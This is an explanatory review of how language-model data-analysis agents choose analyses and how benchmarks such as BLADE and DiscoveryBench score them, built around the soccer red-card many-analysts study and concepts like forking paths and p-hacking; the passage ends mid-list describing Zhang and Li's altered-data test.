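# How language-model agents reason statistically and choose analyses when they interpret data

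## What a data-analysis agent does and the statistics used to judge it

A data-analysis agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that can also run code. Someone gives it a dataset and a question. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides on the next step, and it repeats this until it writes a report with a conclusion. Along the way, it has to decide which rows to drop, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit. Two competent analysts can make these choices differently and reach different answers. Methodologists learned this by studying human researchers, largely in psychology and the social sciences, and most of the vocabulary for judging agents comes from that work.

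A good running example from that literature is the question of whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) compiled a table of 146,028 rows, one for each player-referee pair that had met in a match. It covers 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) later made the question a test item in *BLADE*, a benchmark for data-analysis agents, and Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents on the same table in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

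### One session, step by step

Bertran and colleagues used a fairly typical set-up. A session on the soccer data goes roughly like this, with each analysis decision marked.

1. The agent receives a prompt with the hypothesis, the location of the data file and the exact quantity to report. It has a Python session that keeps earlier results in memory, a command shell and a file editor. *Decision: which quantity to estimate.* Here the researchers took it themselves. A user who only asks "is there bias?" leaves it to the agent.
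2. The agent loads the file, prints the column names and counts the gaps. Photographs existed for only 1,586 of the players, and the raters did not always agree: one put 626 players in the lightest category, the other 451. *Decisions: what to do with unrated players, and whether to average the two ratings or use one.*
3. It writes code that turns raw columns into variables. *Decisions: what counts as the outcome, and which other facts about players and referees to bring in.*
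4. It fits a statistical model and reads the result. *Decisions: which model, and how to handle the fact that the same player and the same referee appear in many rows.*
5. It revises. Perhaps the model failed to run, or an estimate looks odd, so the agent changes something and fits again. *Decisions: what to change, when to stop, and which fitted model to keep.*
6. It writes a report with an estimate, a measure of uncertainty and a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis, and hands over its code. *Decisions: how strongly to word the conclusion, and which of the discarded results to mention.*

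Bertran and colleagues stopped each run at 250 messages or 60 minutes. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, made the revision step explicit. Their agents fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, logged all of them, and then picked one of the hundred to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Gu and colleagues sort analysis decisions into three kinds: choosing the concepts (such as a player's physical presence), turning columns into variables that represent them (such as body mass index, from height and weight), and choosing the statistical model. These cover the session up to the first fitted model but leave out revision and reporting, which are trickier because the agent has already seen a result that could influence its choices.

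### Three forks in the soccer question

One choice is how to define the outcome. The column list published by mverseanalysis has separate counts for yellow cards, red cards and "yellow-reds", which are second yellow cards in one match and also send the player off. An analyst interested in sendings-off would add the yellow-reds to the reds. Another might think that bias shows most in a referee's judgment of a single foul, and count only straight reds.

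Covariates are the other variables an analyst puts in the model so that it compares players who are alike in those respects. Analysts usually include a covariate because it may be a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can create or hide an association between them. For example, if some leagues have more dark-skinned players and also stricter referees, a raw comparison would show a skin-tone gap even if every referee treated players alike. But the table records each player's league and club only at the time of data collection, while the red cards cover his whole career, so for many players the adjustment uses the wrong league. One of the human team leaders noticed that including league and club might have made some teams' results non-significant. The coordinators then asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without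 them, and let each team decide whether to change its final answer.

The last choice is the statistical model. In a linear model, skin tone adds a fixed amount to the outcome. In a logistic model, it multiplies the odds of a card, and in a Poisson model, the outcome is a count of cards. Silberzahn and colleagues converted all the estimates to odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin with the odds for one with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The median was 1.21 among the teams with linear models, 1.34 with logistic and 1.36 with Poisson. The groups are small and the teams also differed in their covariates, so this gap can't be attributed to the model alone.

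A specification is one complete set of such decisions, and it yields one estimate. Every human team used the number of games as a covariate, and together the teams drew on 14 others. Including or excluding each of those 14 gives 16,384 possible sets of covariates. With two outcomes and three model families, that makes 98,304 specifications, not counting the different ways to handle missing photographs. Many of these specifications would be hard to defend, but plenty would be reasonable.

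### What the numbers in the report mean

The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. For the soccer data, Bertran and colleagues fixed it as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. An odds ratio would be a different estimand. If nobody fixes the estimand, two analysts can appear to disagree when they have estimated different quantities.

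The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, here that skin tone makes no difference to red cards. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis were true, and the analyst had fixed the analysis before seeing the data, about 3 of every 100 repetitions of the study would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance the result is a fluke. This mistake is common enough that Gelman (2014), in *I didn't say that! Part 2*, disowned a wrong definition in the magazine version of one of his own papers.

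Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The false-positive rate is how often a test gives a significant result when there is no effect. It is 5% for a valid test that uses this threshold when the analysis is fixed in advance.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided the model is right. It accounts for sampling variation but not for the choice of specification. For example, one team analyzing the soccer data fitted a multilevel logistic model and got an odds ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.71. Another team fitted a log-linear model to the same table and got 1.02, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.03, which does not overlap the first.

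A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence. Many machine-learning methods use random numbers in training, so their scores change even when only the seed does. Agents add more randomness because a language model normally samples its next words. Bertran and colleagues kept that sampling on so that runs with identical prompts could make different analysis choices.

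### Flexibility, forking paths and p-hacking

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how much a researcher's choices can raise a 5% false-positive rate. They drew data for two groups of 20 from the same distribution, so any significant effect was a false positive, and allowed the researcher some ordinary choices. They repeated each scenario 15,000 times and counted how often at least one of the available tests was significant.

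| Freedom | False-positive rate at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and dropping one or none | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. After controlling for father's age, they obtained the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The 60.7% false-positive rate assumes a researcher who tries everything on the list and reports whatever works, so it is closer to an upper limit for those four freedoms than to a typical rate. They attributed this behaviour to researchers' desire for a significant result and to the fact that the right choice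 is often ambiguous, rather than to malice.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made a subtler point: the problem does not require trying anything twice. They write $y$ for the data, $T$ for the test and $\phi$ for the analysis decisions, and compare four procedures:

- $T(y)$: there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- $T(y;\phi)$: there are many possible tests, and the researcher chooses one before seeing the data.
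- $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Researchers accused of running many tests tend to reply, truthfully, that they ran only one, but this does not show that they chose it in advance. Gelman and Loken think that most are doing $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single test in which the analysis choices $\phi$ depend on the data $y$. Suppose an agent looks at the soccer data, sees that straight reds are rare, adds the yellow-reds to get more events, fits a single model and gets p = 0.03. It had a decent reason for adding them, but it might well have kept to straight reds if the first table it printed had shown a clear pattern in them. The p-value assumes that the analysis would stay the same if the study were repeated, and here it might well have changed. *Forking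 paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, opens with a reader asking whether this is just multiple testing under another name. The two problems are close, but here the other tests are ones the researcher would have run if the data had been different, and the choices include how to clean and code the data as well as which comparison to make.

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible specifications. It arises from the question and the data, whether or not anyone abuses it. P-hacking is choosing a specification or test because of its result, then reporting it as if it had been planned. An analyst who picks one valid specification in advance keeps the 5% false-positive rate no matter how many alternatives there were, although a colleague might have picked another and got a different answer. The forking-paths case lies between the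 two, because the data shaped the choice but the analyst did not search for a particular result.

One can measure what an agent would have done with other data by starting it afresh on altered data, whereas one can only guess what a human researcher would have done. Miao and colleagues did a version of this with survey data in which they had randomly broken the link between the two variables of interest.

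### How much human analysts disagree

Agents should be judged against the level of agreement among human analysts, which is far from perfect. Silberzahn and colleagues gave the soccer table to 29 teams with 61 analysts, 38 of whom held a doctorate. Each team received comments on its methods from about five other teams before submitting a final analysis, which should have made the analyses more similar. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and the teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, and the peer ratings of their analyses each explained little of the variation in results.

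The 20–9 split overstates the disagreement between the teams. No team found a significant effect in the other direction, and 26 of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48. The largest estimate, 2.93, had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out very little. Much of the split comes from applying a significance threshold to results that differ modestly in estimate and precision.

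*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) found a wider spread. In that study, 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same cross-country survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's workflow in detail, expecting it to explain the differences, but it explained very little. Beliefs may matter more on this question than they did in the soccer study. Miao and colleagues cite a study of 42 teams with a stated view on immigration, in which pro-immigration researchers tended to report positive effects and anti-immigration researchers tended to report negative ones.

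Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the 73 teams had not all tested the same hypothesis. They could choose between two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas as different as pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common research situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that look suitable, and not to find the best test. That is a fair defence, but Engzell's point still limits what the spread in results can show, because a team that found an effect on support for pensions does not contradict one that found none for housing. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for their agents to avoid this problem.

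An agent's soccer report should be judged on whether the agent made decisions that competent analysts would defend, allowed for noise (including the noise of its own sampling), kept the result from driving its choice of analysis, and drew a conclusion that fits the evidence. The report should not lose marks merely because another agent or team got a different number. An agent can meet the first three criteria and still fail the last. Silberzahn and colleagues say that their table can show how strongly skin tone and red cards go together but cannot identify causes, so concluding that referees punish players for their skin colour is an overclaim, whatever the odds ratio.

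## How agents' analysis decisions compare with those of experts

To test whether an agent makes decisions that competent analysts would defend, Gu and colleagues collected such decisions for BLADE, which pairs 12 datasets with one research question each. Besides the soccer question, these include whether gender affects mortgage approvals, whether having children makes extramarital affairs less likely, and how age, sex and help from another chimpanzee influence how well chimpanzees crack nuts. The questions come from research papers, statistics textbooks and studies in which many analysts worked on the same data.

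### Building the expert reference

Eleven analysts produced the reference decisions. Seven were graduate students, three were data scientists in industry and one was a quantitative researcher in finance. They reported an average of six years of experience. They analyzed the data independently and recorded every decision. To widen the range, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, suggest more decisions. The analysts then judged whether each other's decisions and GPT-4's were justifiable, and met to settle the ambiguous cases.

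Experts agreed with 80% of the conceptual variables that other experts proposed, but with only 13% of GPT-4's. For data transformations, the figures were 75% and 27%. The test was slightly unfair to GPT-4 because the prompt for conceptual variables asked for one that the experts had not already listed, which ruled out most of the good options. But the prompt also let GPT-4 answer "none", which it probably should have done more often.

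The final reference contains 536 decisions: 118 conceptual variables, 246 transformations and 172 modelling decisions. The soccer question accounts for 16 of the conceptual variables, 77 of the transformations and 41 of the modelling decisions.

Gu and colleagues also wrote 188 multiple-choice questions that ask for the most or least justifiable option, 168 of them about transformations. They counted a decision as justifiable only if all the experts approved it, and as unjustifiable if a majority rejected it. These rules exclude many of the contested decisions. Some of the wrong answers were also easy to spot because they were transformations meant for a different variable. The best general-purpose models of 2024 did well on these questions, but writing a whole analysis is harder.

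### Matching an agent's analysis to the reference

For the harder task, the agent submits a list of conceptual variables, a function that transforms the data and a function that fits a statistical model. The same analysis can be described and coded in many ways, so Gu and colleagues needed a different matching method for each part.

A conceptual variable is a concept with a short description and a role as a supposed cause, an outcome or a control. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compares the agent's description with those in the reference. "Player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is" should match if they have the same role.

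For transformations, GPT-4o first splits the agent's code into single operations of seven types, such as filtering rows, deriving a new column or filling in missing values. A program then arranges these into a data-flow graph, which links each operation to the columns it reads and changes. If an agent averages the two skin-tone ratings and separately adds up each player's red cards, the order of these steps doesn't matter, and they sit on separate branches. When a column in the agent's graph has exactly the same values as a column in the reference, the agent gets credit for every operation that led to that column, even if the agent made mistakes elsewhere.

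Requiring exact values is strict, since an agent that drops rows below 0.45 on some measure would fail if the expert dropped those below 0.5. Gu and colleagues therefore also use a looser match, which requires the same operations on the same columns but ignores the numbers. This looser match can't distinguish a sensible cutoff from a silly one.

To check the agent's statistical model, GPT-4o translates the agent's code into a plain description, such as a linear regression on certain columns, and compares it with the descriptions in the reference. A stricter version also checks that the model contains the right conceptual variables. Neither version covers the model's finer settings.

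### Precision, coverage and F1

For one type of decision, let $G$ be the set of reference decisions and $R_i$ the set that the agent submits in run $i$. Precision is the share of a run's decisions that appear in the reference. Coverage@$k$ is the share of the reference that $k$ runs reach between them:

$$\text{precision}(R_i)=\frac{|R_i\cap G|}{|R_i|},\qquad \text{coverage@}k=\frac{|(R_1\cup\dots\cup R_k)\cap G|}{|G|}$$

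The F1 score, $2pc/(p+c)$, is the harmonic mean of average precision $p$ and coverage $c$. It is closer to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for poor coverage with high precision alone.

Suppose the reference for the soccer question lists ten conceptual variables and the agent runs twice. In the first run, it names skin tone, red cards, games played and position, which are all in the reference, so that run's precision is 4/4. In the second run, it names skin tone, red cards, games played, physique and the player's birthday. The birthday is not in the reference, so that run's precision is 4/5. Average precision is 90%. The two runs together include five of the ten reference variables, so coverage is 50% and F1 is 64%.

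If the second run had repeated the first, every decision would match and precision would rise to 100%, but coverage would fall to 40%. F1 would therefore fall to 57%, even though the agent had made no mistakes.

The effect is stronger for statistical models because an agent submits only one per run. When the reference contains more models than there are runs, Gu and colleagues calculate coverage by dividing by the number of runs instead. Even then, an agent that submits the same approved model in all ten runs has a precision of 100%, a coverage of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

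### What the models of 2024 scored

Gu and colleagues tested nine models in a single turn, in which each model wrote its analysis from a description of the data. They also ran five of the models as agents, which could take up to ten steps in a notebook to run code and look at the data. The overall F1 score is an average over the three types of decision, weighted by the number of reference decisions of each type.

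| Model | F1, single turn | F1, agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.5 | 37.2 |

The best score was about 45, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top few scores overlap. Coverage consistently rose when a model could explore the data, especially for transformations and statistical models, where it helps to know what the columns contain. But F1 clearly rose only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It fell slightly for Claude and Gemini, so their precision probably dropped, although the differences are small enough to be noise.

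Agents' coverage over ten runs stayed below 27% for transformations and below 13% for statistical models with the right variables. As Gu and colleagues calculate coverage, 13% means that ten runs together found little more than one distinct statistical model from the reference. Precision for statistical models was below 35%, so even the best agent matched a reference model in at most about a third of runs.

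The individual analyses were often too simple. Many submissions, particularly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not transform the data. GPT-3.5 often fitted a model with one explanatory variable and no controls. On a dataset about teaching evaluations, GPT-4 did not compute the share of students who had responded, and often used only one of the two columns needed to compute it. Some errors were more basic. One submission from DeepSeek-Coder, a small coding model, used a column called "RefCountry" that is not in the soccer dataset.

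Gu and colleagues compared these scores with results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Models that were better at programming tended to have higher precision, but the link with coverage was weaker. Gu and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for getting one solution right, which may not teach it to produce several different ones. The HumanEval score they used also rewards one correct solution, because it measures whether a single attempt passes the tests. Nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion about this difference.

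### Can an unlisted decision be sound?

BLADE gives no credit for a decision that the eleven experts neither thought of nor approved, though some of these decisions are surely valid. Zhang and Branson (2026) encountered this problem in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, where they asked agents to convert mouse brain recordings from eight papers into a common format. For one dataset, three runs recorded a variable in seconds where the expert's solution used minutes. The instructions had not specified a unit and the choice made no difference to the later analysis, but an automatic comparison with the expert's solution can reject a valid choice like this. Zhang and Branson therefore had two people grade each decision on a five-point scale that includes "ok" for a valid but less than ideal choice and "better" for one that improves on the expert's.

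Other benchmarks handle the problem differently. The rubrics for *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, list several valid paths for a task, and a separate procedure covers unanticipated solutions. OpenAI instead tried to remove the ambiguity from *GeneBench Pro*. External experts reviewed 82 of its 129 problems, and OpenAI redesigned those in which the data did not sufficiently determine the answer. This makes scoring much easier, but it removes most of the analytic flexibility that BLADE was built to test.

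One could also try to make the list of choices complete. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue that any list fixed in advance will miss real choices. They point to the agent study by Bertran and colleagues, in which about a third of 1,120 decisions fell outside the categories the researchers had prepared. The system built by Balaji and colleagues uses language models to extract decisions from the code of many finished analyses, and a person checks the result. This shows which choices analysts made, but Balaji and colleagues leave it to human judgment whether the analysts should have made them. Because a complete list would include every choice, sound or not, it could no longer serve as a standard.

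An F1 of 45 does not mean that an agent performs 45% as well as a human expert, because experts also disagree with each other. Gu and colleagues do not report what score a new expert would get. But the experts agreed with only 75–80% of each other's decisions, even when they saw them written out, so a twelfth expert would probably fall well short of full precision.

Later benchmarks give some idea of how often one competent person's judgment matches another's. For *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 PhD students and postdocs read research project records and chose between two plans, one of which reflected a senior researcher's correction. They picked that plan in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents stop when the evidence does not justify going on, three experts reviewed a sample of decisions without seeing the benchmark's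 labels. The majority disagreed with the label on 4 of 20 decisions marked "go" and 1 of 40 marked "no-go".

### Does a good analysis need diversity?

F1 combines precision and coverage. For a single report, precision is the relevant measure, because coverage is a property of a set of runs. Someone who asks an agent a question once and gets a well-justified answer has no reason to care whether nine other runs would have used different analyses.

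Gu and colleagues have a reasonable case for also measuring coverage. They liken ten runs to ten independent analysts, and the soccer study showed how much one learns from seeing several defensible analyses side by side. If every run picks the same specification, we learn little from their agreement about whether the result would survive a different one. But making the model's word choice more random can also raise coverage, and Gu and colleagues chose a fairly high randomness setting for this reason. A low coverage score could mean that the agent can't come up with the alternatives, or that it can but sensibly chooses one.

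Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) treat variation between runs as a warning sign in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They reran analyses of BLADE's datasets with changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns. The agents' choice of main explanatory variable varied least, their choices of control variables and statistical model varied more, and their conclusions varied most.

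These views are compatible. Variation is useful when the runs stay within the defensible options and the user sees all of them, but it is a problem when an irrelevant column changes the answer and the user sees only one run. BLADE's coverage score can't distinguish these cases, because nobody checks why two runs differ. It would be better to report precision and coverage separately, and to ask an agent directly for alternatives when the user wants them.

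### How reliable is a language model as the matcher?

Two of BLADE's authors checked 615 outputs of the GPT-4o matching steps. They found 93% correct for matching conceptual variables, 97% for splitting transformation code into operations, 97% for translating statistical-model code into words and 92% for matching the statistical models. Each statistical model goes through the last two steps, so about 89% of these judgments are right if the errors are independent. That is accurate enough to distinguish a weak language model from a strong one, but it makes differences of one or two points less certain. GPT-4o was also one of the language models tested, and GPT-4 had contributed to the reference, so the scores may slightly favour OpenAI's models.

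Judging whether a decision is sound is much harder than judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Zhang and Branson had two human raters grade 1,236 decisions, then asked coding agents to grade the same ones. The first rater marked 159 as wrong or concerning.

| Who graded | Flagged, of these 159 | Flagged, of the 1,077 others |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, with the expert's solution | 114 | 219 |
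| Codex, with the expert's solution | 137 | 332 |
| Claude, without it | 45 | 87 |
| Codex, without it | 89 | 234 |

The agents missed many of the errors when they didn't have the expert's solution. When given it, they found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms, often because a decision differed superficially from the expert's. If GPT-4o is similarly literal when it matches decisions in BLADE, it has left some sound decisions unmatched and the true scores are a bit higher.

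The human raters are also an imperfect standard. They agreed on 90% of decisions, but a rater who approved everything would have agreed with the first rater on 87%. The second rater flagged only 60% of the decisions that the first had flagged.

### Scoring the conclusion

BLADE evaluates an analysis only up to the fitted model, so an agent could choose the right variables, fit a sensible regression, misread the coefficient and still get a full score. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave evaluating interpretation to future work, since interpretation can depend on an analyst's subjective view of the problem. DiscoveryBench, another benchmark from 2024, scores the final claim instead.

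Some newer benchmarks also compare the agent's result with an expert's. *NIBench* (2026), which covers brain imaging, checks an agent's conclusions claim by claim against reference conclusions. It separates reversed conclusions from cases in which only one of the two conclusions is that the evidence is undetermined. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) uses standard statistical tools, rather than a language model, to compare agents' analyses of particle-physics data with an expert reference analysis. This avoids the problem of judging whether an agent's answer matches the expert's, but it works best when the answer is a number. It also can't show whether an agent that got the right number made good decisions along the way.

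### What newer agents do

There appears to be no published BLADE F1 score for a model from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 score of 45 should not be used to judge current agents. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran newer agents on BLADE's datasets, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. However, they had GPT-4o compare each report with the expert analysis and grade the report's correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10, so their scores can't be compared with F1 scores.

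The main finding was that the agents' tools made a large difference. When the agents used statistical models designed to print results that a language model can read easily, average grades rose by 8% for Codex and by up to 73% for the weakest agent. On the mortgage data, the new tools helped agents notice a small effect of gender, and Claude Code's grade rose from 5.9 to 7.8. Some of the gain may reflect clearer reports rather than better decisions, since clarity is a third of the grade.

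Rewolinski and colleagues compared one newer agent, Codex with GPT-5.2, with the human teams on the soccer question. Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored each from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and the agent scored its own conclusions on the same scale. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs scored above 50. The agent's conclusions were therefore broadly similar to those of the human teams, although some runs used prompts that deliberately pushed it towards yes or no. Memorization may also explain some of the agreement, because the soccer study is famous and Rewolinski and colleagues note that BLADE's datasets may have been in models' training data. Memorization would also be a problem for a new F1 score, because several of the datasets have worked analyses in textbooks.

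Zhang and Branson's study is the most detailed recent comparison with experts, although it covers preparing data for analysis rather than a full analysis. Their main evaluation ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on each of eight datasets. The first rater accepted 87% of the agents' decisions, but each run involved about 26 decisions, so the average run had more than three that the rater did not accept. Only 11 of the 48 runs passed every automatic check. Few of the failures were crashes or coding errors. More often, the agents kept the wrong trials or neurons, chose an unsuitable time resolution, or guessed what a variable meant from its name without checking.

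Newer models and a revised prompt improved the results. The best combination was Opus 5 with a prompt that Zhang and Branson had rewritten after seeing the earlier failures. Agent judges that had the expert's solution gave it an average score of 91%, but some of its runs still contained errors.

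## Whether agents find the published result, and whether they get it from the data

*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent reaches the right conclusion, which BLADE doesn't score. In 264 tasks from published work, it gives the agent a paper's data and a question, then compares the agent's answer with the paper's finding. It also includes 903 synthetic tasks.

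### A finding in three parts

Majumder and colleagues treat a hypothesis as a sentence with three parts: the context $c$ (the conditions under which it holds), the variables $v$ (the concepts involved), and the relationship $r$ (how those concepts are connected). One finding in the benchmark is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467).

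Each task leaves out one of a finding's three parts (the context, the variables or the relationship), and the agent has to recover it. Leaving out the relationship here gives the question of how socioeconomic status affects degree completion for women compared with men. Leaving out the context or the variables makes the task harder, because the agent has to search through more possibilities to find the group in which a relationship holds or the factors behind it.

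The agent receives the data files, a description of each column and the question, and has to work out which columns the question refers to. For example, a question about land use and introduced plants in Catalonia requires a column called "habitat type". Some tasks have an easy and a hard version. In one, the easy version includes a column for body mass index, while the hard version has only height and weight.

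The 264 real tasks come from more than 20 papers in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. Majumder and colleagues included a finding only if they could reproduce it. Doing so took up to 90 hours per dataset for well-known public data, and about 30% of attempts failed. They also looked through 785 entries in Zenodo, an open research archive, but only three code repositories passed all their checks. When they found something in their own analysis that the paper had not reported, they sometimes made it a task as well, so some answers do not appear in the papers.

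For the synthetic tasks, a language model invented a topic, a hypothesis and formulas linking the columns. Majumder and colleagues then generated data from the formulas, added noise and deleted some values. Because these tasks are invented, an agent can't have read the answers in a paper. The number of steps between the available columns and the answer is also a fairly clean measure of difficulty.

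### The hypothesis match score

A language model acts as the judge. It splits the agent's hypothesis $h^p$ and the reference hypothesis $h^g$ into simpler claims, identifies the three parts of each claim, and pairs the claims whose contexts are equivalent. If $M$ is the set of pairs, the score is

$$\text{HMS}=\text{ctx}_{F1}\times\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\text{var}_{F1,i}\times\text{rel}_i$$

The context and variable scores are F1 scores between 0 and 1. The relationship gets 100 if it matches exactly, 50 if the agent's version is broader but includes the right one, and 0 otherwise.

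Suppose the reference contains two claims about a product: its popularity rises in proportion to age among men under 20, and falls with age among men over 40. The agent reports only that popularity depends on age among men under 20.

- **Context.** The agent's one context is right, but it found only one of two. Precision is 1 and coverage is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67.
- **Variables.** The reference lists gender, age and popularity. If the judge credits the agent with age and popularity, precision is 1, coverage is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8.
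- **Relationship.** "Depends on" is broader than "rises in proportion to", so the agent gets 50.

The score is 0.67 × 0.8 × 50, or about 27 out of 100, which is low for an answer with nothing false in it. Because the score multiplies its parts, an answer with the wrong relationship scores zero even if everything else is right. The best system in the 2024 tests scored above zero on only 44% of the real tasks, so its average combined zeros on most tasks with some fairly good answers.

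A competent analyst could also reach a different conclusion from the same data and score zero. Majumder and colleagues tried to write questions with only one answer, but the soccer study shows how hard that is.

### Scores since 2024

Majumder and colleagues tested three language models in several set-ups. These are the scores on the real tasks:

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4 preview | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
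| Guesses without seeing the data | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Writes all its code at once | 15.5 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| Alternates between reasoning and code (ReAct) | 15.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Separate planner, coder, analyst and critic (DataVoyager) | 15.4 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Sees its true score and tries again | 24.5 | 19.5 | 22.5 |

The best score without outside feedback was about 16. Letting an agent look at its results and revise didn't help, and neither did adding a critic. The 24.5 in the last row came from an agent that saw its true match score after each of up to three attempts. No real user could provide that score, because calculating it requires knowing the answer.

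Performance fell sharply once the reference analysis needed more than about ten steps. The best agent without feedback averaged 25 in economics and 23 in sociology, but 7 in engineering and 0 in biology, where tasks relied more on advanced statistics. It did well on simple correlations but scored zero on spatial analysis and ecological modelling.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) later included 239 of DiscoveryBench's real tasks in a larger suite of tests for research agents, where DiscoveryBench is the only benchmark in the data-analysis category. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 33.7 in a simple ReAct loop, and cost about four cents per task. GPT-5 scored 30.5 in the same loop. The 95% intervals are about five points either way, so the top few agents are effectively tied.

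Comparing these scores with those from 2024 requires some care because the judge changed. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026) followed AstaBench's procedure with its default judge, GPT-4o, whereas Majumder and colleagues had used an earlier GPT-4 model. But a ReAct agent using GPT-4o scored 15.4 in the original tests and 13.2 in AstaBench, so the new procedure doesn't seem to give higher scores. Most of the improvement from 16 to 34 is therefore probably real.

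More recent progress has been slower. In April, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which maintains the suite, tested newer models for its *AstaBench update* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest in data analysis, but Ai2 describes the rise in top scores there as only moderate, compared with substantial gains in coding and complete research projects. The best results also cost more, at $0.18 to $0.44 per task. These tests predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

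It is hard to tell how much of this slowdown comes from the agents and how much from a scoring rule that accepts only one answer. Current models do much better on some other data analysis tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81% on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a set of biology data investigations.

### Why a matching answer is weak evidence of analysis

Llama-3 scored 11.5 on DiscoveryBench without seeing any data. With the data, it scored between 11.5 and 13.5, except when it was told its true score. Having the data therefore made almost no difference for this model. Some of its guesses may have come from papers in its training data, and others from general knowledge, such as the expectation that a richer family background goes with more schooling. GPT-4o scored zero without data because it declined to guess, so its score is little evidence of what it remembered.

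A remembered answer gets the same match score as one the agent worked out. Majumder and colleagues graded only the outcome because several analyses can lead to the same finding. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which adapts DiscoveryBench's tasks, notes that the score measures agreement with the reference, not whether the agent carried out its analysis correctly.

Running the benchmark without data shows how much of the average score a model can get by guessing, but not which answers were guesses. AstaBench lists no no-data scores for the newer models it tests, which may have memorized more of these papers than Llama-3 had.

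Reading the agent's code doesn't fully establish whether its answer came from the data either. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes two agents that run the same code on the original data, see the same output and give the same answer. Only one would have changed its answer if the data had supported a different one. A grader that sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, so telling them apart requires changing the data.

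### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li did this with questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies of single cells. The data record how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Zhang and Li looked for questions that one simple statistic could settle and found 22. They dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's answer. An agent that relied on the data would probably have lost marks on those four, while one that remembered the paper would have done fine.

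One of the remaining 18 questions asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value of the four. Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data:

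- **Preserved.** They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The data still support PECAM1.
- **Withdrawn.** They deleted PECAM1, so the data can no longer settle the question.
- **Reversed.** They swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a gene associated with muscle stem cells, in every cell. The data now support PAX7.

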